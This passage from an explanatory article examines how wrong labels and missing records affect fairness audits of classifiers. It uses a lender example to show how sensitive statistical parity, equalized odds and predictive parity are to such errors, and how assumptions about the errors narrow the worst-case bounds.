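The researchers trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, using three algorithms and six fairness constraints, and calculated how large each gap could be as the amount of error increased. Statistical parity was the least sensitive to error. Gaps in true or false positive rates were more sensitive, and equalized odds was more sensitive still because it takes the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity was generally the most sensitive, although the order varied between datasets.

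The lender's figures help to explain this. Statistical parity is calculated without the label, so wrong labels can't affect the calculation, but selection bias can. If ten people were missing from the lender's table, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.35 to −0.23. Predictive parity compares false discovery rates, and correcting one label among group B's 20 approved borrowers changes that group's rate by 1/20. The correction also changes the number of people who repaid, which partly offsets its effect on the true positive rate.

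Robustness is not a sufficient reason to choose statistical parity, however, because the metric ignores whether decisions were correct.

Wrong labels and missing people can together make an audit uninformative. The researchers audited a classifier that had been trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. The upper bound on the equalized odds difference reached 1, the highest possible value. Small groups make such extremes easier to reach. Women recorded as earning over $50,000 are only about 4% of the table, so if the audit compares men and women, all of their labels could be wrong within the 5% allowance.

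### Worst cases and likely cases

These bounds are worst cases, as *The Fragility of Fairness* acknowledges. The lender's equal opportunity difference is −0.33 only if all ten lost payments belong to rejected borrowers in group B. If the lost payments were randomly selected from the recorded defaults, the probability of that would be about three in 1,000. Unlike a confidence interval, the bounds don't indicate which values are likely.

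Knowing how the errors arose can narrow the range of possible disparities. Suppose the lender lost payments in a computer failure unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Within each group, the borrowers whose payments went missing would have the same approval rate, on average, as the other borrowers who repaid. The true positive rates would stay at 0.80 and 0.70, and the equal opportunity difference would be −0.10 however many payments were missing. The researchers prove this for any table with errors of this kind.

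But the assumption that errors don't depend on the classifier's predictions may be false. If payments go missing more often for people who pay in cash, and the classifier also gives those people low scores, the errors do depend on the predictions. An auditor who assumed otherwise would get a precise but wrong answer. The researchers therefore recommend calculating the bounds with few assumptions first, then adding others one at a time to see which ones narrow the bounds.

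Additional records can replace some assumptions. A bank that has kept its rejected applications can run the classifier on them and calculate the statistical parity difference for all applicants. It still won't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so it will need bounds for equal opportunity and predictive parity.
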